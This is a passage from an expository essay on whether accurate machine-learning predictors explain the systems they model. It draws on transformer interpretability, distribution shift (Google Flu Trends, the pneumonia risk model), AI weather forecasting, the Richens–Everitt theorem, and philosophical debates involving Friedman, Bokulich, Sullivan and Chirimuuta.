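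They then made every head attend equally to all positions. If these heads carry out the nesting rule, removing their pattern should make the transformers worse at it. This happened in transformers whose heads always favoured the positions that violate the rule. Transformers with a more common type of head, whose preference depended on how the string ended, followed the rule more closely without the pattern. In these transformers, the pattern had interfered with the rule even though it predicted the rule correctly.

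These heads therefore indicate which rule a transformer has learned, but they do not always help to carry it out. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues accept this and argue that predicting behaviour is worthwhile even if the interpretation is wrong about the mechanism. A correct prediction about new inputs is thus evidence that an interpretation is useful, but not that it describes how the network computes.

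The intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effect on those strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on the new strings. Someone who tested the heads only on ordinary strings could have concluded that they hardly mattered.

The researchers repeated the study with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which of two grammatical rules a transformer would apply to new sentences, but removing the pattern left the transformer's behaviour essentially unchanged. In both studies, the researchers knew the possible rules in advance and could compare many transformers to see which patterns went with which rule. Someone predicting the behaviour of a single large language model usually doesn't know the possible rules and doesn't have a set of similar models to compare.

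## What happens to the measurements when the system changes

The transformers that classified brackets all did well on familiar strings but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones. A measuring instrument can likewise give wrong readings under conditions unlike those in which it was calibrated. When a model is used under conditions that differ from those in which it was fitted, statisticians call the difference a distribution shift.

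### New inputs and new relations

The probability of an input x together with a target value y is P(x) · P(y given x), and a shift can change either factor. If only P(x) changes, the model receives inputs that were rare or absent in its data (covariate shift). If P(y given x) changes, the same input goes with different target values than before (concept shift).

Suppose an engineer measures braking distances on a dry road at speeds between 40 and 60 km/h. The true distance in metres is v²/200, where v is the speed, but the engineer fits a straight line, 0.5v − 12.3. The line is accurate to within about a third of a metre in this range, and held-out tests at the same speeds confirm it. At 120 km/h, the line predicts 48 metres, but the car needs 72. The relation between speed and distance has not changed, but the line was a good approximation only between 40 and 60 km/h.

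Now suppose it rains and the tyres have half their usual grip. At 50 km/h the car needs 25 metres to stop instead of 12.5, but the line still gives 12.7. This failure is harder to notice than the one at 120 km/h because 50 is still within the original range of speeds. To catch it, the engineer has to measure new distances or know that rain matters. In the physical formula d = v²/(2μg), v is speed in metres per second, μ is grip and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula works for both changes because speed and grip enter it separately, though someone still has to find out what μ is on a wet road.

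People can also change the relation by acting on a model's output. Suppose 30% of the patients a model flags as high-risk return to hospital within a month. Nurses start phoning the flagged patients, and the share falls to 15%. The model now predicts twice the actual risk, although it is still right about what would happen without the calls. If the hospital refits the model to the new records, it will predict 15%. If a manager then cancels the calls because the risk looks low, the share will rise to 30% again.

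### Flu searches, asthma and inflation

In 2008, Google began using the frequency of certain searches to estimate how many American doctor visits were due to flu-like illness. Its engineers had chosen 45 search terms by comparing 50 million common ones with official figures. On held-out data, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, which took a week or two longer to appear.

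The service, Google Flu Trends, then largely missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. Google revised the model, but from August 2011 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the model's average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from older official figures. They suspected that news coverage and Google's own changes, such as suggesting related searches, had led people to search for flu terms more often, but they could not confirm this because Google had not published the terms. Combining the searches with the official figures reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches still contained information about flu even though the model's calibration had failed.

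The asthma case shows the danger of acting on a prediction more clearly. In the 1990s, researchers used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients.

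The rule was correct as a forecast for patients who get the usual care, but using it to send people with asthma home could have killed them, because they would have lost the care that made the rule true. In Pearl's notation, P(death given asthma) was low, but P(death given asthma and do(send home)) may well have been high. A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because they could not see what similar rules it might contain.

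Even without a hidden treatment, a good forecast may help little in choosing what to do. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of a school that can offer either tutoring or financial aid. Midterm grades may predict very well who will graduate, but a survey about part-time jobs may be more useful for choosing between the two. The paper proves that, in a large class of models with yes-or-no variables, even knowing the outcome in advance is generally not the most useful information for choosing an action. The exception is when a single action would help everybody who would otherwise fail.

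The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about government policy in 1976. Suppose that unemployment u depends on how far inflation π exceeds the inflation that people expect, πᵉ:

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ).

While everyone expects 2% inflation, the data follow u = 6 − 0.5π, and a regression will find this line. A government that wants 3% unemployment would conclude from this line that it needs 6% inflation. This works briefly, but once people expect 6%, actual and expected inflation are equal, and unemployment returns to 5% with higher inflation than before. The regression accurately summarized the data under the old policy, but the new policy changed the expectations on which the relation depended. In Woodward's terms, the relation was not invariant under the intervention. Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and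 the available technology. His critics reply that economists can be wrong about which things those are.

### Why tide tables keep working

Tide tables also come from fitting past records, and they stay accurate for decades. The method, which Lord Kelvin introduced in the 1860s, describes the height of the water at time t as a sum of regular waves:

h(t) = h₀ + Σ Aᵢ cos(ωᵢt − φᵢ).

Astronomers know the frequencies ωᵢ from the motions of the earth, moon and sun. The main lunar wave repeats every 12.42 hours and the main solar wave every 12 hours. Only the average height h₀, the sizes Aᵢ and the delays φᵢ come from the harbour's own records. Ordinary regression can find them because A cos(ωt − φ) equals a cos ωt + b sin ωt for suitable numbers a and b.

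If the lunar wave has an amplitude of 2 metres and the solar wave 0.7, the difference between high and low water is 5.4 metres when the two coincide and 2.6 when they oppose each other. They coincide every 14.8 days, which produces the spring tides. A year of readings is enough to fit the main waves, and a known correction accounts for an 18.6-year cycle in the moon's orbit.

A future date is a new input only in a trivial sense, because it repeats combinations of the same cycles. The network with one tent for each hour had no such cycles. But the tables also depend on the harbour, since the numbers Aᵢ and φᵢ summarise how the coast and seabed alter the tide, without describing either. At Hamburg, where engineers have repeatedly deepened the Elbe, the tidal range has grown from about 2 metres in 1900 to more than 3.5, and a table fitted in 1900 could not have predicted this change. The tables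 also leave out storms, which can raise the water by metres.

Users of tide tables therefore know why the frequencies will stay the same and what might change the rest. Google's engineers had no comparable reason to expect people to keep searching in the same way.

### Weather forecasts by neural networks

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. An AI weather model is a neural network fitted to about 40 years of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physical model. The network uses the present state of the atmosphere to predict its state some hours later. For longer forecasts, its output becomes its next input.

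The leading AI and physical forecasting systems now produce ensembles, which are sets of forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the physical ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using temperatures over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, the error score of Google's WeatherNext 2 was 25% lower than that of the physical ensemble. A standard statistical correction lowered the physical ensemble's score by 14%.

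The AI ensembles also did better on record heat. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, while 9–17% were hotter than every member of WeatherNext 2. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations gave the same ranking with a smaller gap (62–63% against 50–52%).

The results are more mixed for tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds, for which ECMWF's ensemble was closer to the reference data.

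### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Earlier in the year, the evidence on record-breaking weather had seemed to favour physical models. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three networks that give a single forecast instead of an ensemble. Over all of 2020, these networks mostly did better than ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. But when a place broke its record for heat, cold or wind, the physical model was more accurate at nearly all forecast lengths. The networks predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks cannot extrapolate properly beyond their training data.

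Wessel and colleagues object that a network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict an average. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The best single forecast by squared error is 39 °C, so even an ideal network of this type would never predict a record here, and its forecast would be 3 °C too low whenever one occurred. An ensemble can show a 50% chance of a record.

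This explains why the networks predicted too few records, but not why the physical model had smaller errors when records were broken. On days that reached 42 °C, a single run of a physical model with equally good information would predict 36 °C half the time, so it would also be 3 degrees too low on average.

The choice of reference data seems to explain part of the difference. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison for 2020. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three networks had smaller errors than the physical model when the forecasts were checked against ERA5. When they were checked against the physical model's own starting analyses, the physical model had the smallest errors. For wind records, it had smaller errors than the networks with either reference. The choice of score matters too. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations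 of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), the physical model tends to do better if the score counts only the events that happened, and the networks tend to do better if it penalises false alarms more than misses.

Van Velthoven and colleagues then tested four AI ensembles on 2022. Their two-day forecasts scored 18–34% better than the physical ensemble's at the threshold of the old heat record, and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. But there were only 28 cases that extreme, and much of the advantage came from fewer false alarms. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the advantage at the record threshold came from cases in which no record was broken.

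These results are evidence against the general claim that AI models fail when conditions exceed past records. They are weaker evidence that the models can extrapolate, because a temperature never before recorded in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the networks were trained on data from both.

### Disturbances, small errors and unseen storms

Researchers can disturb a model and see whether it responds as the atmosphere would, instead of scoring its forecasts. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather this way. It is one of the three networks that Zhang and colleagues later tested. Hakim and Masanam started from an average atmosphere, smoother than any real day in the training data, and added a local disturbance. Nothing in the training prevented a local disturbance from affecting the whole globe at once, and they expected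 this to happen.

When Hakim and Masanam heated the tropics in the network's simulation, waves spread outwards over days, in the pattern that theory predicts. When they lowered the pressure surface over the Pacific without adding any wind, air first flowed towards the low and then turned, over about six hours, until it ran nearly parallel to the contours, as the earth's rotation requires. Weak low-pressure systems grew into hurricanes only if they were deeper than about 5 hectopascals at the start, and one that intensified rapidly with moisture in the air died out without it. Hakim and Masanam conclude that the network has encoded realistic physics. They did not run the same experiments in a physical model, so the agreement is only qualitative.

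Other disturbances gave less reassuring results. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) added random noise to the starting conditions of several neural networks. Two of them, Aurora and SFNO, removed the noise and then produced realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled into physically unrealistic states, and the noise severely disrupted two others.

The networks also lack the butterfly effect. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest, so making the starting measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast only a little. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that small errors in AI models grow no faster than large ones. They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. A physical model run backwards soon breaks down because friction and mixing destroy information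 about the past. But one of the networks made useful estimates of the weather up to 6.5 days earlier.

They trace both oddities to training data that leave out fast, small-scale processes. To test this, they used the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables behaved like the weather networks. A network trained on all the variables at every time step showed a butterfly-like effect and broke down when run backwards, as the equations do. But its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

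Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps, showed the same trade-off. The version with a 24-hour step made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version came closer to reproducing the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. A shorter step also gives errors more chances to accumulate, which could account for some of the loss. In the Lorenz system, though, networks without the fast variables mostly lacked the butterfly effect even at the shortest step, so step length is not the whole explanation. As with the noisy orbits, the more accurate predictor was less like the physics. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the more accurate model learns the average influence of small-scale processes on large ones without inheriting their rapidly growing errors.

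The easiest way to test whether a network can forecast storms stronger than any it has learned from is to remove the strong storms from its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the network FourCastNet on data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, then tested them on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class. The central pressure of these storms fell below 970 hectopascals, while the training data contained no tropical pressure below 988. The forecasts barely went below 980. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any in training, the network predicted that the storm would weaken.

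A control version was trained without a random quarter of the data but with all the strong storms. It did fairly well, so the amount of data was not the problem. All versions predicted ordinary weather about equally well, so the usual test scores would not have exposed the failure. Versions trained without the strong storms of only one ocean did better there than versions trained without any strong storms, evidently because they had learned from similar storms in another ocean. They did not learn from the deep lows of higher latitudes, which form by a different process.

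Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other current networks, but they tested only one. Wessel and colleagues recommend similar removal experiments for other extremes. Until researchers run such experiments on the 2026 ensembles, it will be unclear how those systems would handle an event with no counterpart in the training data, despite their good scores on record heat.

### A theorem about adapting to change

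The weather networks handle some changes well and others badly. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what a system must know to handle a very wide range of them. They use "agent" for anything that chooses a decision to get the highest average score, including a program that makes diagnoses. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment is a causal Bayesian network that includes every common cause of its variables.
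- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. Forecasting fits this condition, and steering a car does not.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that some shifts call for a different one.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred and makes the best decision without further training. It does so after every local intervention, which changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions.

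Under these assumptions, anyone who knows how the agent is scored can use its decisions to work out the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the score. The theorem holds for all environments except a set of measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem.

Suppose that securing a boat costs 40 dollars and that a storm does 100 dollars of damage to an unsecured boat. The best policy is to secure the boat if the chance of a storm is above 40%. We tell the agent only that somebody has forced the barometer's needle down. If it relies on the true diagram, it puts the chance of a storm at 22% and leaves the boat unsecured. If it relies on the diagram in which the barometer drives the pressure, it puts the chance at 60% and secures the boat. We can therefore tell from its decision which diagram it relies on.

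We can find the probabilities by mixing interventions. We tell the agent that somebody will force the air pressure down with probability q and will otherwise prevent any storm. If low pressure brings a storm with probability p, the overall chance of a storm is pq. We raise q until the agent starts to secure the boat, which happens at about 57%. At that point pq is 40%, so p is 0.40 / 0.57, or 70%, as in the original example.

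An agent that only comes close to the best decisions must still have an approximate causal model. As long as the permitted loss is small, the errors in the model grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be impossible to recover. In the boat example, after someone forces the needle, securing the boat costs 40 dollars, while leaving it unsecured costs an expected 22. An agent allowed to lose an average of 18 dollars more than it would with the best decisions could therefore act on the wrong diagram.

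Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model is enough to find good decisions after such shifts. They sum up the implication as "no competence without understanding". Rowan reaches a similar conclusion about engineering models by assuming that physical systems obey fairly simple differential equations. Richens and Everitt do not need that assumption, but their proof requires success under a far wider range of changes than anyone tests in practice. They expect agents robust to fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment.

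The theorem limits the claim that a system can predict well without explaining, but does not refute it. A system that made the right decision after every intervention would contain the information that a causal explanation needs. Accuracy under one set of conditions is not enough for the theorem to apply, because it shows how the system decides under only one of the many shifts. For example, the versions of FourCastNet that had never been given a strong hurricane predicted ordinary weather well, but the theorem gives no reason to think that they contained a causal model of hurricanes.

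"Learned" here means only that somebody could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions. The theorem does not show that the model exists as a separate part of the network, and an enormous table with the best decision for every shift would satisfy it too. Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that a network gives scientists an explanation only if it contains one and they have good reason to accept it, and that they typically do not know whether it contains one. Richens and Everitt's method could in principle extract a causal model for them to examine. But to know that the agent's decisions are good after every intervention, scientists would have to know what each intervention does, and nobody can carry out most of those interventions on the atmosphere.

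## Whether a model must resemble a system in order to explain it

On the mechanistic account, a model explains a system only if the model's parts correspond to parts of the system. But physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as if they had no size, and economists explain prices by assuming that managers calculate perfectly. If these count as explanations, a model can explain a system without resembling it in every respect. If a model that misdescribes the atmosphere could explain the weather, scientists would have less reason to look for a causal model inside a weather network.

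### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

The best-known argument for ignoring resemblance comes from the economist Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Standard theory assumed that a firm expands until the cost of one more unit (marginal cost) equals the income from it (marginal revenue). Critics objected that managers don't make decisions this way. Friedman replied that firms only need to behave as if their managers did, just as an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he had worked out the paths of the balls with complicated formulas. Friedman held that the only relevant test of a theory is whether it correctly predicts the phenomena economists want to explain with it.

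Friedman even held that the most important theories have the least realistic assumptions, because they predict a lot from very little and so leave almost everything out. His simplest example is the formula s = ½gt² for the distance a body falls in a vacuum. For a steel ball 2 centimetres wide that drops 20 metres from a roof, the formula gives 2.02 seconds, and the ball takes about 2.04. A feather takes far longer than the formula predicts. So does the same ball if it falls from 3,000 metres, because it stops speeding up at about 60 metres per second and needs roughly 50 seconds instead of 25. He concluded that we can find out whether the air matters only by checking where the formula works.

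But someone who knows that air resistance grows with speed can work out in advance that the formula will fail for the longer fall, which no one could tell from a record of accurate predictions from rooftops alone. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made this objection in 1992 with the example of a used car. A test drive shows how the car runs today, but buyers also look under the bonnet because they want to know how it will run next year.

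The same problem arises with firms. Suppose a shopkeeper always charges 50% more than her goods cost, and loses e = 3% of her sales for each 1% increase in price. The most profitable price is e/(e − 1) = 3/2 times the cost, so she behaves exactly as if she calculated marginal revenue. If a competitor opens nearby and e rises to 5, a shopkeeper who really maximised profit would cut the markup to 25%, while one who followed a habit would keep it at 50%. Friedman answered that firms that stray too far from maximum profit tend to go out of business. He may have been right, but this is a claim about a mechanism, and economists can test it by studying which firms survive.

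The economist Paul Samuelson objected in 1963 that a theory's assumptions are among its consequences, so a false assumption is a false prediction. Friedman could reply that economists don't use the theory to predict how managers think, but that reply lets the theorist decide which failures count. The philosopher Alan Musgrave argued in 1981 that Friedman had misdescribed his own examples. A physicist who uses the vacuum formula for a steel ball assumes, correctly, that the air makes no noticeable difference, not that there is no air.

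### What false models get right

The ideal gas is a similar case. A molecule of mass m that flies back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart hits the same wall every 2L/v seconds. Each time, it transfers a momentum of 2mv, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure

p = Nmv²/V,

where V is the volume and v² now stands for the average squared speed in that direction. This average depends only on the temperature, so halving the volume at a constant temperature doubles the pressure.

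Real molecules have a size, attract one another and collide constantly. But at everyday pressures, size and attraction change the pressure of nitrogen by much less than 1%, and collisions only pass momentum from one molecule to another. When the gas is compressed to a four-hundredth of its volume, the molecules take up much of the space, and the pressure rises well above the value from the ideal gas formula.

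*Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth* (Bokulich, 2016) discusses an account by the philosopher Michael Strevens that fits this case. Strevens divides an idealised model into the factors that make a difference to the outcome and the false statements that indicate what makes no difference. On this account, treating molecules as points conveys that their size doesn't matter here, and Strevens can maintain that only the true part of the model explains the outcome.

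Bokulich doubts that scientists can always separate the two parts, and argues that a fiction can help to explain. Her example is Newton's explanation of the tides. The moon pulls more strongly on the near side of the earth than on the far side, and the difference is proportional to M/d³, where M is the moon's mass and d its distance. The sun has 27 million times the moon's mass but is 390 times as far away, so its effect on the tides is about 27,000,000 / 390³ = 0.46 times the moon's. The moon is about 10% closer at its nearest point than at its farthest, which makes its effect 1/0.9³ = 1.37 times as strong.

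In Einstein's general relativity, gravity is a curvature of space and time, not a force. The force in Newton's explanation of the tides therefore does not exist, but the explanation still gives correct answers about how the tides would change if the masses or distances changed. Bokulich calls this a pattern of counterfactual dependence and holds that fictional models can explain by capturing such patterns.

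Bokulich (2009), in *Explanatory Fictions*, had earlier used electrons to argue that a model can explain a system without resembling it. Quantum mechanics rules out definite orbits for electrons, but physicists use imaginary orbits from classical mechanics to explain patterns in the light that atoms absorb. The orbits can't cause the patterns because they don't exist. Yet when the magnetic field around the atom changes, the calculated orbits and the observed pattern change together.

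Craver and Strevens deny that false models explain. According to Bokulich, this is because they take explanations to be the actual causes and mechanisms in the world, and a fiction is neither. She replies that Craver also wants to tell good explanations from bad ones and describes explanation as a scientific achievement. Neither makes sense if an explanation is, for example, a flow of sodium ions. Her reply removes one reason for denying that fictions explain, but it does not show that they do, because explanations could be descriptions and still have to be true.

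Scientific realists, who think that successful theories are at least roughly true, can disagree about whether they must modify their position to accept explanations that use fictions. Bokulich adopts a moderate realism to accommodate such explanations. Zorzato (2023), in *Fiction and Reality*, agrees that they are compatible with realism but argues that realists don't have to modify their position.

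The dependence must let us work out what would happen after an intervention, as Newton's formula does for a change in the moon's distance. A barometer reading can predict a storm but does not explain it, because changing the reading would not change the weather. The false models that pass this test usually resemble their targets in some ways. Newton's explanation includes a real moon at a real distance, and the ideal gas has molecules that hit walls. A mechanist could accept both as incomplete descriptions of a mechanism. The electron orbits are harder to accept this way, because nothing in the atom corresponds to them.

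### Sullivan on missing evidence

Physicists know which of their assumptions about a gas are false, but researchers often don't even know what assumptions are built into a large neural network. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that this opacity limits understanding less than a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a board with two types of counters that stand for people of different races. A counter moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. With eight neighbours, it stays if three are of its own type. After several rounds the board is segregated, although a counter can stay where it is without a majority of its own type around it.

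Schelling used coins on a chequerboard, and others have programmed the model in many ways. Knowing more about a particular program would not help anyone understand cities. Researchers needed evidence that preferences about neighbours influence where people actually move. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". The first limited evidence came about 20 years after the model, which until then offered only a how-possibly explanation. It showed how segregation could arise without racist institutions, but not why any actual city is segregated.

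She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. The first recognises skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low, and she thinks the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

The second, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It was unexpectedly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of illness. Sullivan infers that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests rather than on the causes of disease. Researchers can draw hypotheses from the network, but they would need clinical or long-term studies to establish why particular patients fall ill.

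The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91% of the time, and it did the same for women 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation and facial features. But link uncertainty is very high here because, as the developers also noted, the network used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

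The three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help us understand, so Sullivan concludes that opacity can't account for the difference. In a later paper, Sullivan describes opacity as largely an external problem of connecting the model to its target.

The comparison shows that outside evidence matters, but opacity could still limit what we learn from all three networks. The medical evidence is about moles and cancer, not what a particular network does with a photograph. A classifier can be accurate without using the features doctors know about, as the network that relied on doctors' ink marks shows. Sullivan accepts that researchers need a general idea of which features a network uses, and she thinks maps of the influential parts of an image can provide it. That view is somewhat optimistic, since such maps can differ among equally accurate networks and look plausible even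 for untrained ones.

Beisbart adds that we may have strong evidence that a network tracks correlations in the real system, and therefore little link uncertainty, even if nothing in the network would count as an explanation.

### Networks as toy models

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan defends her view that neural networks function in science like toy models such as Schelling's checkerboard, even though a network may have millions of parameters and Schelling's model has one rule.

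One objection is that a model must resemble a system to represent it. The skin-cancer network, for example, receives pictures that its developers have shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels and turned into lists of numbers. Sullivan answers with the philosopher James Nguyen's account, in which a model represents a system if there is a key for translating facts about the model into true claims about the system. A photograph of Barack Obama with inverted colours supports the same conclusions about him as a normal one, if the viewer knows the colours are inverted. For Schelling's board, the key translates a result that is certain in the model into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have mild preferences is susceptible to segregation.

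We know the key to an inverted photograph, but researchers would have to discover the key to a network's internal activity, which Sullivan acknowledges may be unknown. They would also have to restrict the mappings they consider, because Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted mapping can match any algorithm for a task to almost any network that solves it. For people who reject Nguyen's account, Sullivan suggests asking instead whether a network's idealisations fail, for example by distorting something that affects the outcome. She does not yet have a full account of how to recognise such a failure.

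*Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) compares machine-learning models with phenomenological models instead, which reproduce how a system behaves without deriving it from a mechanism.

Moev objects that economists use networks to predict and measure. This counts against the claim that networks function as toy models throughout science, but people can use a model for one purpose and still learn something else from it. As Moev notes, a model of a pendulum can serve as a measuring instrument. The time of a full swing is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so if a pendulum 1 metre long takes 2.006 seconds, g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The same formula helps to explain why longer pendulums swing more slowly.

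### Accuracy and intelligibility in neuroscience

Chirimuuta (2018) argues in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that neuroscientists have to give up some understanding of the brain to get more accurate predictions. One of her examples is decoding signals from the motor cortex, which controls movement, so that a person can steer a robotic arm.

An early method from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires at a rate of, say, 20 + 10 cos(θ − θ₀) times a second, where θ is the direction of the intended movement and θ₀ the preferred one. Suppose that four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and the person wants to move right and upwards at an angle of 30°. The neurons fire at rates of 28.7, 25, 11.3 and 15. The method takes an arrow of length 1 in each neuron's preferred direction, multiplies it by the neuron's deviation from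 20, and adds the results. The sum points 17.3 units right and 10 up, which is the intended angle of 30°.

The method also assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread. If two more neurons preferred up, the result would be 49°. Chirimuuta reports that neuroscientists now think both assumptions are false, but that the brain compensates for the uneven spread when somebody uses the decoder in real time. Later decoders also took the expected path of the movement into account, and the newest ones use neural networks, which are more accurate but much harder to understand.

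Chirimuuta judges intelligibility by a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences without doing exact calculations. Anyone who knows the cosine rule can tell that a neuron whose preferred direction is up will fire faster as the intended movement gets closer to straight up. Someone using a neural network may have to run it to learn how the neuron will respond. Chirimuuta concludes that a simple, partly false model can provide more understanding than an accurate, opaque one.

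Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that this confuses understanding a model with using it to understand the brain. They accept that more accurate models may be harder to understand, but argue that scientists can analyse a network after training it and combine the results with other evidence about the brain. They quote Chirimuuta's answer that even if someone wrote out a network's equations, their number and nonlinearity would make them less intelligible than the older models. Crook and Kästner respond that a model doesn't have to be simple if it is feasible to interpret. On their view, people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can predict it roughly without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and control it, or at least describe how it could be controlled.

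Both sides could be right, since a network may be less intelligible when researchers first train it and more informative once they have analysed it. The small network for modular addition was opaque until researchers found that it was adding angles. That finding was only about the network, and a similar analysis of a motor decoder would still need other evidence to connect it to the motor cortex. Chirimuuta's preference for intelligible models is also risky, because the brain may adapt to the decoder. If it does, good control of a robotic arm is weak evidence that the neurons follow the cosine rule, and scientists who understand the decoder very well may overestimate how well they understand the brain.

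### Pragmatic and explanatory understanding

People in this debate also use "understanding" in two senses. Moev thinks networks provide pragmatic understanding, which he distinguishes from explanatory understanding, citing de Regt and Dieks and a 2025 paper by Michael Stuart. Explanatory understanding requires an explanation of why something occurs. Someone who can predict where the planets will be has pragmatic understanding of the solar system, even without knowing why they orbit the sun. Moev says his view of networks supports those of Stuart and of Phillip Kieval and Oscar Westerblad.

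De Regt's own account combines the two by requiring both an explanation and a theory behind it that scientists have the skill to use.

Pragmatic understanding covers a wide range of abilities. A tide table lets a captain decide when to sail, but it doesn't let an engineer predict what dredging the harbour will do. Someone who could predict the results of every intervention on the harbour would have most of what Woodward requires for an explanation. Saying that a network provides pragmatic understanding therefore means little unless we specify which aims the network helps with.

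Beisbart asks what explanatory understanding would require of someone who uses a network to predict the weather. His example is a set of 32 networks from 2021 that researchers built with almost no meteorological knowledge. He reconstructs a forecast as an argument:

1. Temperature, pressure and other quantities now have certain values.
2. Their later values depend on the present ones in the way the network's function f specifies.
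3. Therefore, they will have certain values later.

The second premise may be true, but it is not a known law, and it does not describe causes or a mechanism in any recognisable form. A physical simulation also calculates later values from present ones, but its programmers used the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, which apply to many systems besides the atmosphere. The network might contain something equivalent, but researchers would have to describe its internal activity in terms of the atmosphere to find out.

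Even then, the scientist would have to be able to apply the explanation to similar cases. Beisbart considers whether they could do this by running the network with different inputs. He objects that the scientist would have this ability only together with the computer, and that it would still not rest on an explanation the scientist knows.

In a 2023 study, researchers trained a network on the observed orbits of bodies in the solar system, and a search for a formula then recovered Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers had supplied part of the explanation themselves by designing the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and building in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". Vafa and colleagues got nonsensical laws from a similar search using a network without this structure.

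He accepts that fitted models can help scientists find causes. In one case, researchers fitted a random forest to climate data and ran it with and without human influence on the earth's energy balance. The model reproduced the observed warming only with that influence, which suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause. But this conclusion is justified only if the model captured the relation correctly and no other cause changes along with the human influence. Researchers must already know a good deal about the climate to defend the second assumption.

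In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) asks whether a network can itself understand something. He proposes a deliberately undemanding standard, which he calls systematic understanding. The network must contain an internal model that tracks real regularities, can be related to the target system in a stable way, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity counts as real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts clearly better than chance, so memorising the data is not enough.

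Freeborn argues that networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is fractured. Their internal variables often don't match the system's natural variables, and their ability comes from many pieces that are each reliable locally, instead of from a few general principles. In one illustration, he trained a network with 697 parameters on 262,144 points to reproduce a smooth landscape he had defined with cosines and exponentials. The network approximated it closely by joining many flat pieces.

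This standard helps explain how a network can do very well on some tasks and fail on others that look easier. But Freeborn acknowledges that it is weaker than the standards for scientific explanations. A tide table made by adding up regular waves would arguably meet this weaker standard too.

### What each side would accept as evidence

The positions differ in what would show that a particular fitted model explains a system, or gives scientists an understanding of it:

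| Philosopher or economist | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|
| Friedman | Accurate predictions of the phenomena in question |
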